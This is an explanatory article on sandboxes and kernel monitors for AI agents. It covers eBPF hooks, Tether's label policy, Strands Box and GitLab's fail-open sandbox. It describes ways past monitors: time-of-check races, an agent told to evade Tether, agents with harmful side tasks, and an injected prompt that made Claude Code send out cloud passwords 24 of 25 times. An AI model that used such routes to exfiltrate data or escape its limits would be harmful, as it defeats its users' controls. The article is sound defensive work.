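On Linux, an administrator can load small programs into the running kernel through a feature called eBPF. The kernel checks that each program is safe to run, attaches it to a fixed point in the kernel's code called a hook, and runs it whenever execution reaches that point. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains that these programs can share tables that persist between events. A program attached to file opening can therefore store information that a program attached to network connections reads later.

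Whether an eBPF program can block an action depends on the kernel hook it is attached to. At a security hook, part of the framework that SELinux and AppArmor use, the program runs before a sensitive operation completes and can return an error that stops the operation. Programs at the other common hooks, tracepoints and kprobes, can only raise an alert. A monitor can then kill the process, but a short message may already have been sent.

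Linux also has security hooks at each read and write, so a monitor can stop a script from using a file handle it inherited. Landlock can't, because it checks only when a process opens a file.

Two older Linux mechanisms work without eBPF. The audit system logs chosen system calls with the account, the path and the result, but can't refuse them. Fanotify reports file events to a program that runs outside the kernel with administrator rights. It can also block a file from being opened until that program allows or denies it, which is how virus scanners use it. If the program crashes, the kernel lets the waiting operations go ahead.

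Windows and macOS make the same distinction:

| Mechanism | Can it block? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF at a security hook (Linux) | Yes | Files, processes and connections |
| eBPF at a tracepoint or kprobe (Linux) | No | Almost anything in the kernel |
| Fanotify (Linux) | Opening, reading and running files | Files only |
| Audit (Linux) | No | Chosen system calls and files |
| Event Tracing for Windows | No | Events from the kernel and from programs |
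| File-system filter driver (Windows) | Yes | Files only |
| Endpoint Security (macOS) | Many file and process events | Mainly files and processes |

Event Tracing for Windows collects events in buffers and delivers them a moment later. Windows calls a filter driver before each file operation, and the driver can block the operation by returning "access denied". Microsoft has to sign the driver because it runs inside the kernel, where a bug can crash the whole computer. On macOS, monitoring software that uses Endpoint Security runs outside the kernel. macOS only notifies the monitor of some events, but for others it holds the operation until the monitor allows or denies it, and it shuts down a monitor that misses the deadline. To block network connections as well, a vendor needs the Windows Filtering Platform or a macOS content filter.

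A tool that only records, such as Microsoft Execution Containers in one of its record-only modes, can help Anna find out what went wrong, but it can't protect the statement.

### The invoice task as the kernel records it

Suppose the assistant reads an invoice, and a second script then mails a summary. A monitor that covers files and connections might record this:

```
09:14:02  python3 (4120)    started by assistant (3987), account anna
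09:14:02  python3 (4120)    open Invoices/0417.pdf for reading
09:14:02  python3 (4120)    read 48,211 bytes
09:14:03  assistant (3987)  send 51,904 bytes to 192.0.2.80, port 443
09:14:06  python3 (4133)    started by assistant (3987), account anna
09:14:06  python3 (4133)    connect to 198.51.100.25, port 465
09:14:06  python3 (4133)    send 2,310 bytes
```

The fourth line records the harness sending the invoice to the model's provider. The last two record the script sending the email. They contain the mail server's address but not the accountant's, because the script encrypted the message before handing it to the kernel. The record would look much the same if the script had sent the 2,310 bytes to a stranger through the same server.

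A kernel monitor also can't see the purpose of an action. According to *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controls on agents, it lacks the agent's reasoning, the user's original request and the context of the session. Vendors therefore can't claim compliance with the specification through kernel monitoring alone. The specification describes the kernel as well suited to enforcing fixed prohibitions, such as "never open Bank", but poorly suited to deciding whether an action matches what the user wanted.

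A message the assistant sends through Anna's mail program appears in kernel-level monitoring under that program's name, and one sent by a connector in the vendor's data centre doesn't appear.

### What application logs miss

The harness's own log fills some of these gaps, because it contains Anna's request, the model's replies and each tool call. But if a tool call starts a script, the log usually has only the command and its output. It doesn't show the files the script opened or the programs it started, unless the script reports them.

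In September 2026, Cui, Gu and colleagues compared the two kinds of record in *Agent-Warden*. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program later read the file. Langfuse, a platform for logging what agents do, recorded the agent's own steps but not the later read. Agent-Warden, which uses eBPF, connected that read to the agent. However, it recorded no prompts or model replies, so it couldn't show why the agent had written the file.

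Another system, AgentSight, tries to combine both views. According to Cui and colleagues, it captures the agent's decrypted conversation with the model, matches it to kernel events by timing, process family and arguments, and has another model interpret the result. This gives an investigator more information, but the model's interpretation can be wrong.

### How Agent-Warden links processes to files

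Agent-Warden gives every process and file a mark that is either on or off. The agent's mark is on from the start, and others change by four rules:

- A child process inherits its parent's mark.
- When a marked process writes to a file, the file gets the mark and keeps it if someone renames it.
- When a process reads a marked file, the process gets the mark.
- When a marked child process ends, its parent gets the mark.

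The last rule is there for short-lived helpers, which may start a job and exit before anything else notices them. All four come down to one update. If an event carries influence from a to b, then

```
mark(b) = mark(b) OR mark(a)
```

A mark means that the agent may have influenced something, not that any particular data moved. The update never clears a mark.

Agent-Warden can store the marks in a table indexed by process number, or attach them to the kernel's record of each process and file. Linux reuses process numbers, so old entries must be carefully removed from the table, whereas a mark attached to a process disappears when the process ends. A mark attached to a file disappears if the computer restarts or the kernel drops its record of the file to free memory.

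The test ran the renamed-file scenario 30 times with each storage method on each of two computers, one with an AMD processor and one with a smaller ARM processor. Agent-Warden reconstructed the complete chain in all 120 runs. But the researchers had written the scenario to produce that chain, so the result shows that the mechanism is repeatable, not how many links Agent-Warden would miss or wrongly add during a day of ordinary work.

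With monitoring on, a test loop that started processes and read, wrote and renamed files 1,000 times took 0.2% to 1.1% longer on the AMD computer and 3.5% longer on the ARM one. This slowdown is small enough for an office PC.

Agent-Warden doesn't follow data through network connections, pipes between processes or memory-mapped files. Anna could use it to see which programs touched a file the agent had written, but not whether her statement left the computer. It also can't block anything yet, though Cui and colleagues plan to look into doing so through security hooks.

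### The gap between a check and its use

A monitor that blocks must check the same thing that the kernel then acts on. The timing attack that Sandlock's supervisor prevents for network addresses also works on a file path, if the monitor reads the path from the script's memory:

```
thread 1   asks to open the path stored at address A
monitor    reads address A: Invoices/0417.pdf   -> allowed
thread 2   writes Bank/march.pdf to address A
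kernel     reads address A: Bank/march.pdf      -> opened
```

The monitor approved one file and the kernel opened another. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Even if the path's text stays the same, the script can make it lead to Bank by replacing a folder on the path with a symbolic link after the check.

Trusted Remote Execution, or Rex, another AWS tool, reduces the risk from links. According to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026), Rex runs scripts in a small language with no direct access to the operating system, checks each operation against a policy, and uses handles instead of paths where it can, so later changes to a path don't affect the operation. Existing Python scripts won't run in Rex because it accepts only its own language.

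A security hook in the kernel prevents both versions of the race. By the time the kernel runs the hook for opening a file, it has copied the path and followed every link, so the hook receives the file itself. For a connection, the hook receives the kernel's copy of the address. The script can no longer swap in a different file or address. A hook at the very start of a system call runs before the kernel has taken these steps, so its check is unreliable, and a tracepoint after the event can't block it.

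*ContractWarden* (2026) uses security hooks to enforce the kind of rule Anna needs. After an agent reads a protected file, the kernel restricts its network access, and the restriction follows the data through intermediate objects. Seccomp, AppArmor and Landlock can't express this rule by themselves because they evaluate each operation separately.

An eBPF program at a security hook has to decide immediately, using information already in the kernel, so it can't wait for Anna to answer a question. Fanotify and Endpoint Security can wait for another program's answer, but the script is paused until that answer arrives.

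### Rules over past events in Strands Box

AWS's Strands Box, a developer preview for Macs with Apple processors, also bases its decisions on what the agent has already done. Its records come from its own software rather than from kernel hooks. Help Net Security describes four checkpoints: an interpreter for shell commands, an interpreter for Python, a broker for MCP servers and a gateway for network traffic. Seatbelt is meant to ensure that the agent can act only through them.

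Each checkpoint asks a policy engine before it lets an action through, and all four write to one shared history. The rules are in Dogwood, a language whose conditions can refer to an agent's past actions and their outcomes, as AWS explains. In plain words, Anna's rule might read:

```
forbid   any web request
when     the agent has read a file in Bank in the last 24 hours
```

It applies whether a shell command or a Python script read the file. Dogwood can also limit how often something happens. In an AWS example, an agent may post three messages in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait instead of looking for a way around it. Rules tied to clock time, such as a limit that resets at midnight, are on the language's roadmap, according to InfoQ (2026).

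The documented gap is that when the user grants files directly in the settings file, `box.toml`, reads of those files bypass the policy engine and leave nothing in the history. The operating system still enforces the grant. If Anna listed the Bank folder there, her rule would never take effect. She has to leave the folder off that list so that the agent can reach it only through the interpreters.

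*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing system, reports further gaps in Box. Programs that Box's shell doesn't implement itself, such as the archiving tool `tar`, run in a separate sandbox that produces no file events. To catch the agent packing Bank into an archive, a rule therefore has to recognise the typed command. Box records an upload's destination, method and size, but not which file the agent sent.

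Copies cause a deeper problem. If the agent copies `march.pdf` to a second file, copies that to a third and uploads the third, a rule about uploading particular data has to retrace the chain from the history. Dogwood needs a separate pattern for each length of chain and each combination of copying methods. With m methods and up to k copies, that comes to

```
m + m² + ... + mᵏ
```

patterns, or 155 for five methods and three copies. A fourth copy would evade them all. One broad rule can instead forbid uploading any file that the agent wrote after it read the statement. This catches chains of any length, but it also blocks a blank form that the agent copied afterwards.

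Box also adds complex software that must be free of serious bugs. Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's post on the design, acknowledges that a bug in an interpreter could let an agent bypass the policy.

### How Tether works

Tether, published in November 2026 by researchers mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, attaches labels to files so that it doesn't have to retrace their history. It handles each command in four steps:

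1. It runs the command in a private layer over the real files. A tracing tool, strace, records the system calls, and a local proxy holds any network request.
2. It translates the calls into eleven kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload.
3. It checks those actions against the policy and the current labels.
4. It commits the file changes if the policy allows everything, and discards them otherwise. The proxy forwards a request only if the policy allows every action up to that point.

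A label has a level of confidentiality (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and a level of trust (Trusted or Untrusted). The model's conversation has a label too. Leaving out some detail, the confidentiality levels change like this:

```
the model reads f          conversation = higher of conversation and f
the model writes to f      f = higher of f and conversation
a command copies f to g    g = f, or the folder's level if that is higher
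upload f                   allowed only if f and conversation are Public,
                           or if the destination is on an approved list
```

If Anna labels her statement Sensitive, the same upload command can get different answers:

```
upload summary.txt                    -> allowed
copy Bank/march.pdf to summary.txt    summary.txt becomes Sensitive
upload summary.txt                    -> refused
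```

Each copy gets the original's label, so one rule covers a chain of copies of any length, and a copy of a blank form stays Public. Copying doesn't change the conversation's label, because the model never receives the text. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a transfer of data between them, even if no data moved.

The researchers wrote the policy in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved that seven properties of their 24-rule policy hold for action sequences of any length. For instance, under the policy, Secret data never enters the conversation or leaves the local network, and an agent that has read Sensitive or Untrusted data can't gain administrator rights. They also proved that adding a permissive rule can't cancel another rule's refusal.

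The proofs start from the eleven kinds of action, so they depend on system calls being translated into those actions correctly. The researchers tested the translation with randomly generated chains of file operations and with an agent instructed to get past the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed gaps such as missing hard links. Strace and the kernel read path names from the script's memory separately, so a race could in principle make strace's record false. Taking the records from security hooks would be sounder.

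### How well Tether did

The main test replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, one on system administration and one on software engineering. In some runs, the agent had a harmful side task as well as its ordinary one. For comparison, the researchers ran Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second model judges each action, on the same runs:

| | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
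|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because the command line didn't show what the scripts would do. Tether ran the scripts and observed what they did, which is an advantage of monitoring system calls.

The 100% applies only to runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. The researchers excluded runs that used databases or background processes, though Tether can block those outright. They also excluded harm that a monitor can detect only by understanding content, such as a malicious change to a permitted file. By their count, such harm occurred in 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other. They refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too much harmless work, so a new user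 would probably get a figure higher than 4.7%.

Tether may suit office work less well than these numbers suggest, because accounting programs usually keep their data in a database and mail programs run in the background. Tether also cannot catch a false ledger entry. The prototype decrypts web traffic only for simulated servers, and strace slowed the experiments noticeably. The basic idea should still work for an assistant's scripts, which read and write ordinary files.

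### Why suspicion spreads

Suppose Anna asks the assistant whether she paid an invoice, and the model reads the bank statement to answer. Its conversation is now Sensitive. Under Tether's rules, every file the model writes from then on is Sensitive too, and the model can upload only to approved destinations.

The only safe assumption is that anything the model writes after reading the statement, even a birthday invitation, might contain information from it. The model can reword a figure or hide it in other text, and a monitor can't determine whether it has. The invoice assistant reaches this state within minutes because it reads untrusted invoices and a confidential ledger on every run. A strict rule against sending after reading would then block the summary it is meant to send to the accountant.

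The harness can clear the conversation's label by starting a new conversation for the next task, but files keep their labels. A person or a trusted program can also lower a label after checking a file. Tether doesn't include that operation, but Sistla and colleagues say it would be easy to add. For the invoice task, the best exception is the small sending program that accepts a fixed form and mails only the accountant.

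Agent-Warden's marks spread even further, because they pass to programs the agent never started. When Anna opens the agent's ledger in a spreadsheet program, Agent-Warden marks the program and every other workbook she saves before quitting it. Agent-Warden only records, so the marks do no direct harm, but after a week they might cover half her files and be of little use to an investigator.

### False alarms, volume and privacy

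Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk. The search opened every file, including secret ones, so Tether had to treat the secret files as read by the agent. Anna's assistant would cause the same problem if it opened her tax return while searching Documents for a lease. Another 50 false alarms came from changes to protected system files that weren't requested in the task, and 7 came from connections to servers that weren't named in it. The researchers consider those refusals correct and suggest turning them into questions for the user.

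Sistla and colleagues point out that when attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack and Tether wrongly stops 4.7% of the rest, Anna gets about 47 false alarms for each real one. At 20 tasks a day, there would be roughly one false alarm every working day and one attack every ten weeks. She would probably be approving alarms without reading them long before the attack came.

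Testing a rule on recorded calls before enforcing it can reduce this. AWS Greenlight, a preview service described in Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), has a language model draft rules and uses automated reasoning to look for conflicts between them. It then shows which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked. Teams can send the approved rules to Strands Box.

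The number of records is also a problem, since a single complex command can make thousands of system calls. Tether leaves out the files that every program reads at startup and groups routine reads of system folders. Older systems based on Linux audit spend much of their time copying events out of the kernel, and some lose events when too many arrive at once. A lost event makes an investigation incomplete. It can do more harm when a rule depends on past actions, because losing the record of reading the statement would let the later upload through. The state that such a rule needs should therefore stay in the kernel, as it can with eBPF, rather than be rebuilt from a log.

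A monitor that covers the whole computer also records what Anna does. File names alone can reveal an illness or a job application, and connection times reveal when she works. If she has employees, she could learn the same things about them. Running the agent under its own account lets the monitor ignore everyone else, except where marks like Agent-Warden's spread to their programs. Systems such as AgentSight, which capture the conversation with the model, also store any documents the model has read.

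The log therefore needs its own protection. The agent shouldn't be able to change it, and shouldn't be able to read it either, because it lists where the confidential files are. A small firm has little reason to keep the log for longer than it needs to notice a problem. If Anna gives the records to a service like Greenlight to draft better rules, that service also receives the file names in them.

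## How reliable is the enforcement, and what does it cost?

Anna's policy for the invoice assistant now covers two folders, one website, one recipient and the clipboard. The policy is a text file, and it has no effect until a program reads it and has the kernel apply it. If that program can't start the sandbox, the script may run with all of Anna's rights, even though the file still looks correct.

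### What Anna has to trust

The kernel enforces the rules on files and connections, so a script that exploits a kernel bug can escape all of them. Sandboxes of all kinds have had flaws, so Anna should install updates promptly.

Some rules also depend on a proxy or a supervisor, and far fewer people have examined those programs than have examined the kernel. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that the widely used parts of the company's sandboxes have been dependable, but that a proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed and let Cowork upload files to a stranger's account. Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer is the one a company builds itself. By that standard, Strands Box requires a good deal of trust because it uses its own interpreters.

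The program that loads the policy also needs protection. GitLab's agents, which work on software projects, run on servers in a sandbox based on Anthropic's open-source Sandbox Runtime (SRT). The agent can't write to the folder that holds SRT's settings. But a project can have a set-up script, which GitLab runs before it applies SRT, so the script runs outside the sandbox and can read the login tokens of whoever started the task. GitLab recommends that a security reviewer approve every change to the script.

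An office assistant has a similar weakness if it reads settings from the folder it works in. A stranger who sends Anna a zipped folder of invoices could include a settings file that loosens the rules. Anthropic advises developers to treat a folder's configuration like a request from the internet and ignore it until the user agrees to trust the folder. For the invoice assistant, it is simpler to keep the policy outside the folder, where only the harness or an administrator can change it.

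### A process, a container or a virtual machine

Seatbelt, Landlock, bubblewrap and restricted tokens confine a process on Anna's ordinary system. A container gives the process a packaged set of files, called an image, and usually its own view of the network, but its system calls still go to the computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, the software that simulates the hardware. A script that takes over the virtual machine's kernel must exploit another flaw to reach the rest of Anna's computer.

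The labels "container" and "virtual machine" can mislead. Docker, the best-known container system, normally runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine on a Mac or a Windows PC, because they need a Linux kernel. Google's gVisor falls between the two. It runs containers, but an ordinary program handles most of their system calls, so the code inside them has little direct contact with the real kernel.

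| | Confined process | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The computer's | The computer's | Its own |
| Programs available | The user's, as far as the policy allows | Those in the image | Those on its own disk |
| User's files available | Those the policy allows | Folders that someone shares | Folders that someone shares |
| Reach of a script that exploits a kernel bug | The whole computer | The whole computer | The virtual machine and its shared folders |
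| Main cost | A detailed policy | Building and updating images | Start-up time, memory and a second system to update |

The main reason to confine a process is convenience. The script can use the fonts, templates and file converters Anna already has, and no one has to build a second environment. OpenAI rejected containers and virtual machines for Codex for this reason. An office assistant may also need a program that exists only on Anna's Windows installation, and a Linux virtual machine can't run it.

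A container behaves the same on every machine, so the vendor can test one image. It holds nothing from Anna's home folder unless someone shares a folder with it. This works well on servers. Anthropic runs code for its chat site, claude.ai, in gVisor containers on its own infrastructure, where files last only for the session. On Anna's PC, a container is probably the least attractive choice, because it is less convenient than a confined process and still shares the PC's kernel.

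A virtual machine gives the strongest separation of the three. NVIDIA recommends one, though it doesn't include a separate kernel among its mandatory controls. Anthropic notes that a virtual machine or container can also hold all of Claude Code, whereas the command sandbox leaves the built-in file tools and MCP servers running directly on the user's computer.

Cowork originally ran the model's loop and all its tools inside a virtual machine, and no program outside could grant an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to sandbox it, and a persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can get that process to run a command unconfined.

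Anthropic later moved Cowork's loop back out of the virtual machine, because any failure during the machine's startup made the whole assistant unusable. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them needed a database on the user's computer. Anthropic considers the loss of security small, since the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. This code includes scripts, but Cowork's file tool now relies on path checks in the application's own code.

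Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, chose the same arrangement for three prototypes. The agent runs on the Mac as usual and sends its commands to a separate Linux system, which can reach only the folders and servers that the user permits. The commands can't modify the agent because it runs outside the Linux system, and Willison finds this boundary easier to audit.

Virtual machines also make monitoring harder. Companies that evaluated Cowork asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Cowork appears to that software as a single process. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

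For the invoice task, running the scripts in a virtual machine seems best, because they need only an interpreter and two folders. The virtual machine won't protect those two folders from the scripts. Cowork can share a folder in a mode that allows writing but not deletion, which would suit Ledger.

### When the sandbox doesn't start

A control fails open if the work continues without it, and fails closed if the work stops. GitLab's agent sandbox fails open by default. GitLab applies it only if all of these conditions are met:

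- The task's Docker image contains SRT.
- The task runs on a runner, a machine that carries out jobs for GitLab.
- The job can create the user and mount namespaces that SRT needs.

If SRT is missing or can't create the sandbox, GitLab writes a warning to the job's log and runs the agent's task without the network rules. The task can run normally, but the agent can contact any server that the runner can. This can happen without an attacker, for example when someone chooses an image without SRT or a server that doesn't permit the namespaces.

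GitLab 19.6 added a setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", that makes the job fail with an error if there is no sandbox. The owner of a top-level group can turn it on for every project in the group, and individual projects can't turn it off. However, GitLab only checks for a command named `srt`. In a project with its own image or set-up script, that command could be any program, so GitLab can't guarantee isolation there.

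GitLab chose this default to keep tasks running, and failing closed can indeed stop work. In *Linux sandbox*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool reports that after an update the agent couldn't run any commands because the sandbox wouldn't start. The user asked for a supported way to turn the sandbox off. This is one person's account, but it shows how users can end up disabling a control that fails closed too often.

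Even so, an assistant that runs scripts without asking should fail closed, because its user has stopped checking each step on the assumption that the sandbox works. If the sandbox isn't working, the harness should refuse to run the script and tell Anna why in the assistant's window, since she won't read a warning in a log. The assistant can stay available for other work. Cowork's current design lets it keep answering, and help find the fault, while its virtual machine is down.

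Some arrangements fail closed without extra code. For example, if a kernel rule blocks everything except the proxy's port, the script has no connection when the proxy crashes. It also helps if someone else applies a second limit. GitLab suggests a firewall on the machine that runs the jobs. On Anna's PC, a firewall rule for the account InvoiceAgent would serve the same purpose, provided the harness still starts its scripts under that account.

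### How much time a sandbox takes

Wang and Zheng timed `echo`, a command that prints a line of text and exits. With Sandlock it took about 6 ms, roughly 5 ms longer than without a sandbox, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. Each figure is the median of 20 runs. Their paper also lists approximate start-up times for other systems:

| System | What it is | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
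| Sandlock | Process sandbox | 6 ms |
| bubblewrap and Firejail | Process sandboxes | 30 ms |
| Firecracker | Small virtual machine | 100 ms |
| gVisor | Container with a substitute kernel | 200 ms |
| Docker, without administrator rights | Container | 300 ms |

These numbers need to be read with care because Wang and Zheng measured their own system, Sandlock, on one workstation with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory, and Wang works for the company that develops it. They describe timing only Sandlock, Docker with administrator rights, and the bare machine, and don't explain where the other figures in the table come from.

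In a test of sustained work, Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, received 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients. It handled about 75,000 requests a second both with and without Sandlock, while in Docker it ran at about 76% of its speed on the bare machine. This test used only Sandlock's default fixed rules. In a separate test, with both ends of the connection in a sandbox, sending each message through the supervisor raised the median time for a short message and its reply from 20 to 55 microseconds.

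These delays matter little to an office assistant. If the invoice task starts 50 scripts, then on the listed figures Sandlock would add 0.3 seconds in total and Docker 15 seconds. Wang and Zheng give a range of 0.1 to 10 seconds for a single model call, so 50 calls at 3 seconds each would take two and a half minutes. The harness can also use one container or virtual machine for the whole task, so that the start-up delay occurs only once, but later steps can then read files left by earlier ones.

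Start-up time matters more to a programmer whose agent runs dozens of short commands a minute than it does to Anna. She should choose based on how strong the separation is and whether the programs she needs will run.

### Policies that are too tight

Writing a policy takes more effort than running it, because programs use files that nobody thinks to list. GitLab at first let its agents write only to the project folder and one subfolder of `/tmp`, Linux's usual folder for temporary files. Models kept trying to use `/tmp` itself. According to GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow*, agents then resorted to fragile workarounds, such as copying whole projects into the working folder. GitLab then allowed writes to `/tmp` and moved the sandbox's settings to a protected folder.

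A similar workaround in the invoice task could put temporary copies of confidential invoices in Ledger, where a synchronisation service might upload them. Giving the script a private temporary folder avoids this. Office programs also tend to save a document by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, so a policy that lets the assistant change `2026.xlsx` but not create other files in the same folder may stop the assistant from saving its changes.

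Rules based on file names can block too much. A user of the code editor Cursor reports in *Sandbox blocks `uv run` due to .gitignore marker file in uv cache* that its sandbox refused access to every file whose name begins with `.git`. The Python tool uv keeps a harmless file called `.gitignore` in its cache, so even a command to print Python's version failed. Each time, the agent asked for approval to run the command outside the sandbox, and granting it removed all the other limits for that command.

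The sandbox's own software can also lack a feature that a task needs. In June 2026, GitLab changed its agents' default configuration, and tasks no longer started in projects that used the default. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) traces the fault to the sandbox's proxy, which didn't support WebSocket, a web connection that stays open for traffic in both directions.

Vendors can spare Anna most of this work. An assistant with a fixed set of tools needs roughly the same system files on every computer, so the vendor can write that part of the policy once, with help from a learning mode like the one in Microsoft Execution Containers. Anna then only has to choose which of her folders and which websites the assistant can use.

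### Prompts that people stop reading

The alternative to a fixed limit is to ask the user. Anthropic found in Claude Code's usage data that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and it reports that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. A better test would mix in some harmful requests and count how many users approved them.

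Asking users for approval less often should help. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox that lets Claude Code run commands within set limits without approval, so it asks only when a command needs to go beyond them. Prompts fell by 84% in the company's internal use, but Anthropic doesn't say how many people used the sandbox, over what period, or how it measured the drop. Its staff are also programmers who know the product well.

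The 84% figure measures the reduction in prompts. It doesn't show that people read the remaining prompts more carefully or that fewer harmful actions got through, since even a sandbox with no limits would eliminate prompts. The reduction in office work would depend on how predictable the tasks are. Anna's invoice script should almost never need an exception, but an assistant that answers whatever she asks will need them more often.

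She is also in a worse position to answer. Anthropic gives the example of this command:

```
find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;
```

It deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and its subfolders. A programmer can probably work that out, but Anthropic doesn't think an office worker should have to. Where judging an exception requires expertise that the typical user lacks, the company wants administrators to set an always-on limit.

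A knowledgeable user isn't a reliable check either. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked routine, but one step told the agent to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside server. The employee ran it. Researchers tried the prompt 25 times, and the model sent the data 24 times. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had no third-party text to treat as suspicious. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network destinations stop such an attack, because they apply no matter who gives the instruction.

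NVIDIA suggests keeping questions as a rarely used fallback. Adapted to Anna's office, its scheme might look like this:

```
always refuse   Bank, saved browser passwords, the assistant's own policy
always allow    read Invoices; read and write Ledger; the supplier's portal
ask each time   anything else
```

Approval can't override the first line, so a hurried click can't open Bank. NVIDIA also recommends asking the user again each time an action would break the sandbox's limits, because a single approval covering all later attempts would let them through without review. If the third line produces several questions a day, the second line probably needs another entry.

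### Testing a policy with harmless actions

Other settings may change what a policy file does, so the file alone doesn't show what the computer will block. For example, a GitLab administrator can stop projects from adding to the list of permitted websites. GitLab then ignores names that a project adds to its allowed list but still applies those it adds to its blocked list. Vendors often document these interactions poorly. Willison (2026) complained in May that it is hard to know how far to trust a sandbox without detailed documentation.

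Anna, or whoever looks after her computers, can instead attempt forbidden actions that would do no harm if they succeeded. GitLab recommends a test task that prints its own evidence. For the invoice assistant, the tester first puts a file called `decoy.txt`, with nothing private in it, in the Bank folder. A short script then tries the following:

```
read    Invoices/0417.pdf                     should work
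write   Ledger/test.txt                       should work
read    Bank/decoy.txt                        should fail
write   Invoices/test.txt                     should fail
read    Bank/decoy.txt from a child process   should fail
connect to the supplier's portal by proxy     should work
connect to example.com by proxy               should fail
connect to example.com directly               should fail
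read the clipboard                            should fail
```

The script includes permitted actions because every forbidden action would also fail if the script were broken or the computer were offline. Wang and Zheng's ten checks of Sandlock also included both permitted and forbidden actions. For the same reason, the tester should run the script once without the sandbox. Every line should then work, and any line that still fails can't be used as evidence about the sandbox. The clipboard should contain a harmless word during the test.

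The assistant has to start the script in its usual way, because a script the tester runs from an ordinary terminal has the terminal's rights. The built-in file tool may run outside the sandbox, so it needs its own attempt to read the decoy. The result should come from the system's error message, because the model may be wrong about whether it can open Bank. The model may also decline to try, and the next model or the next injection may not produce the same refusal.

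The tester can also check what happens when the sandbox is missing by stopping the proxy or renaming the sandbox program on a spare computer, then starting the same script. If the decoy's contents appear, the assistant fails open.

These tests cover only the routes someone thought to try. They take a few minutes, so Anna can repeat them after every assistant update, operating system update or policy change.
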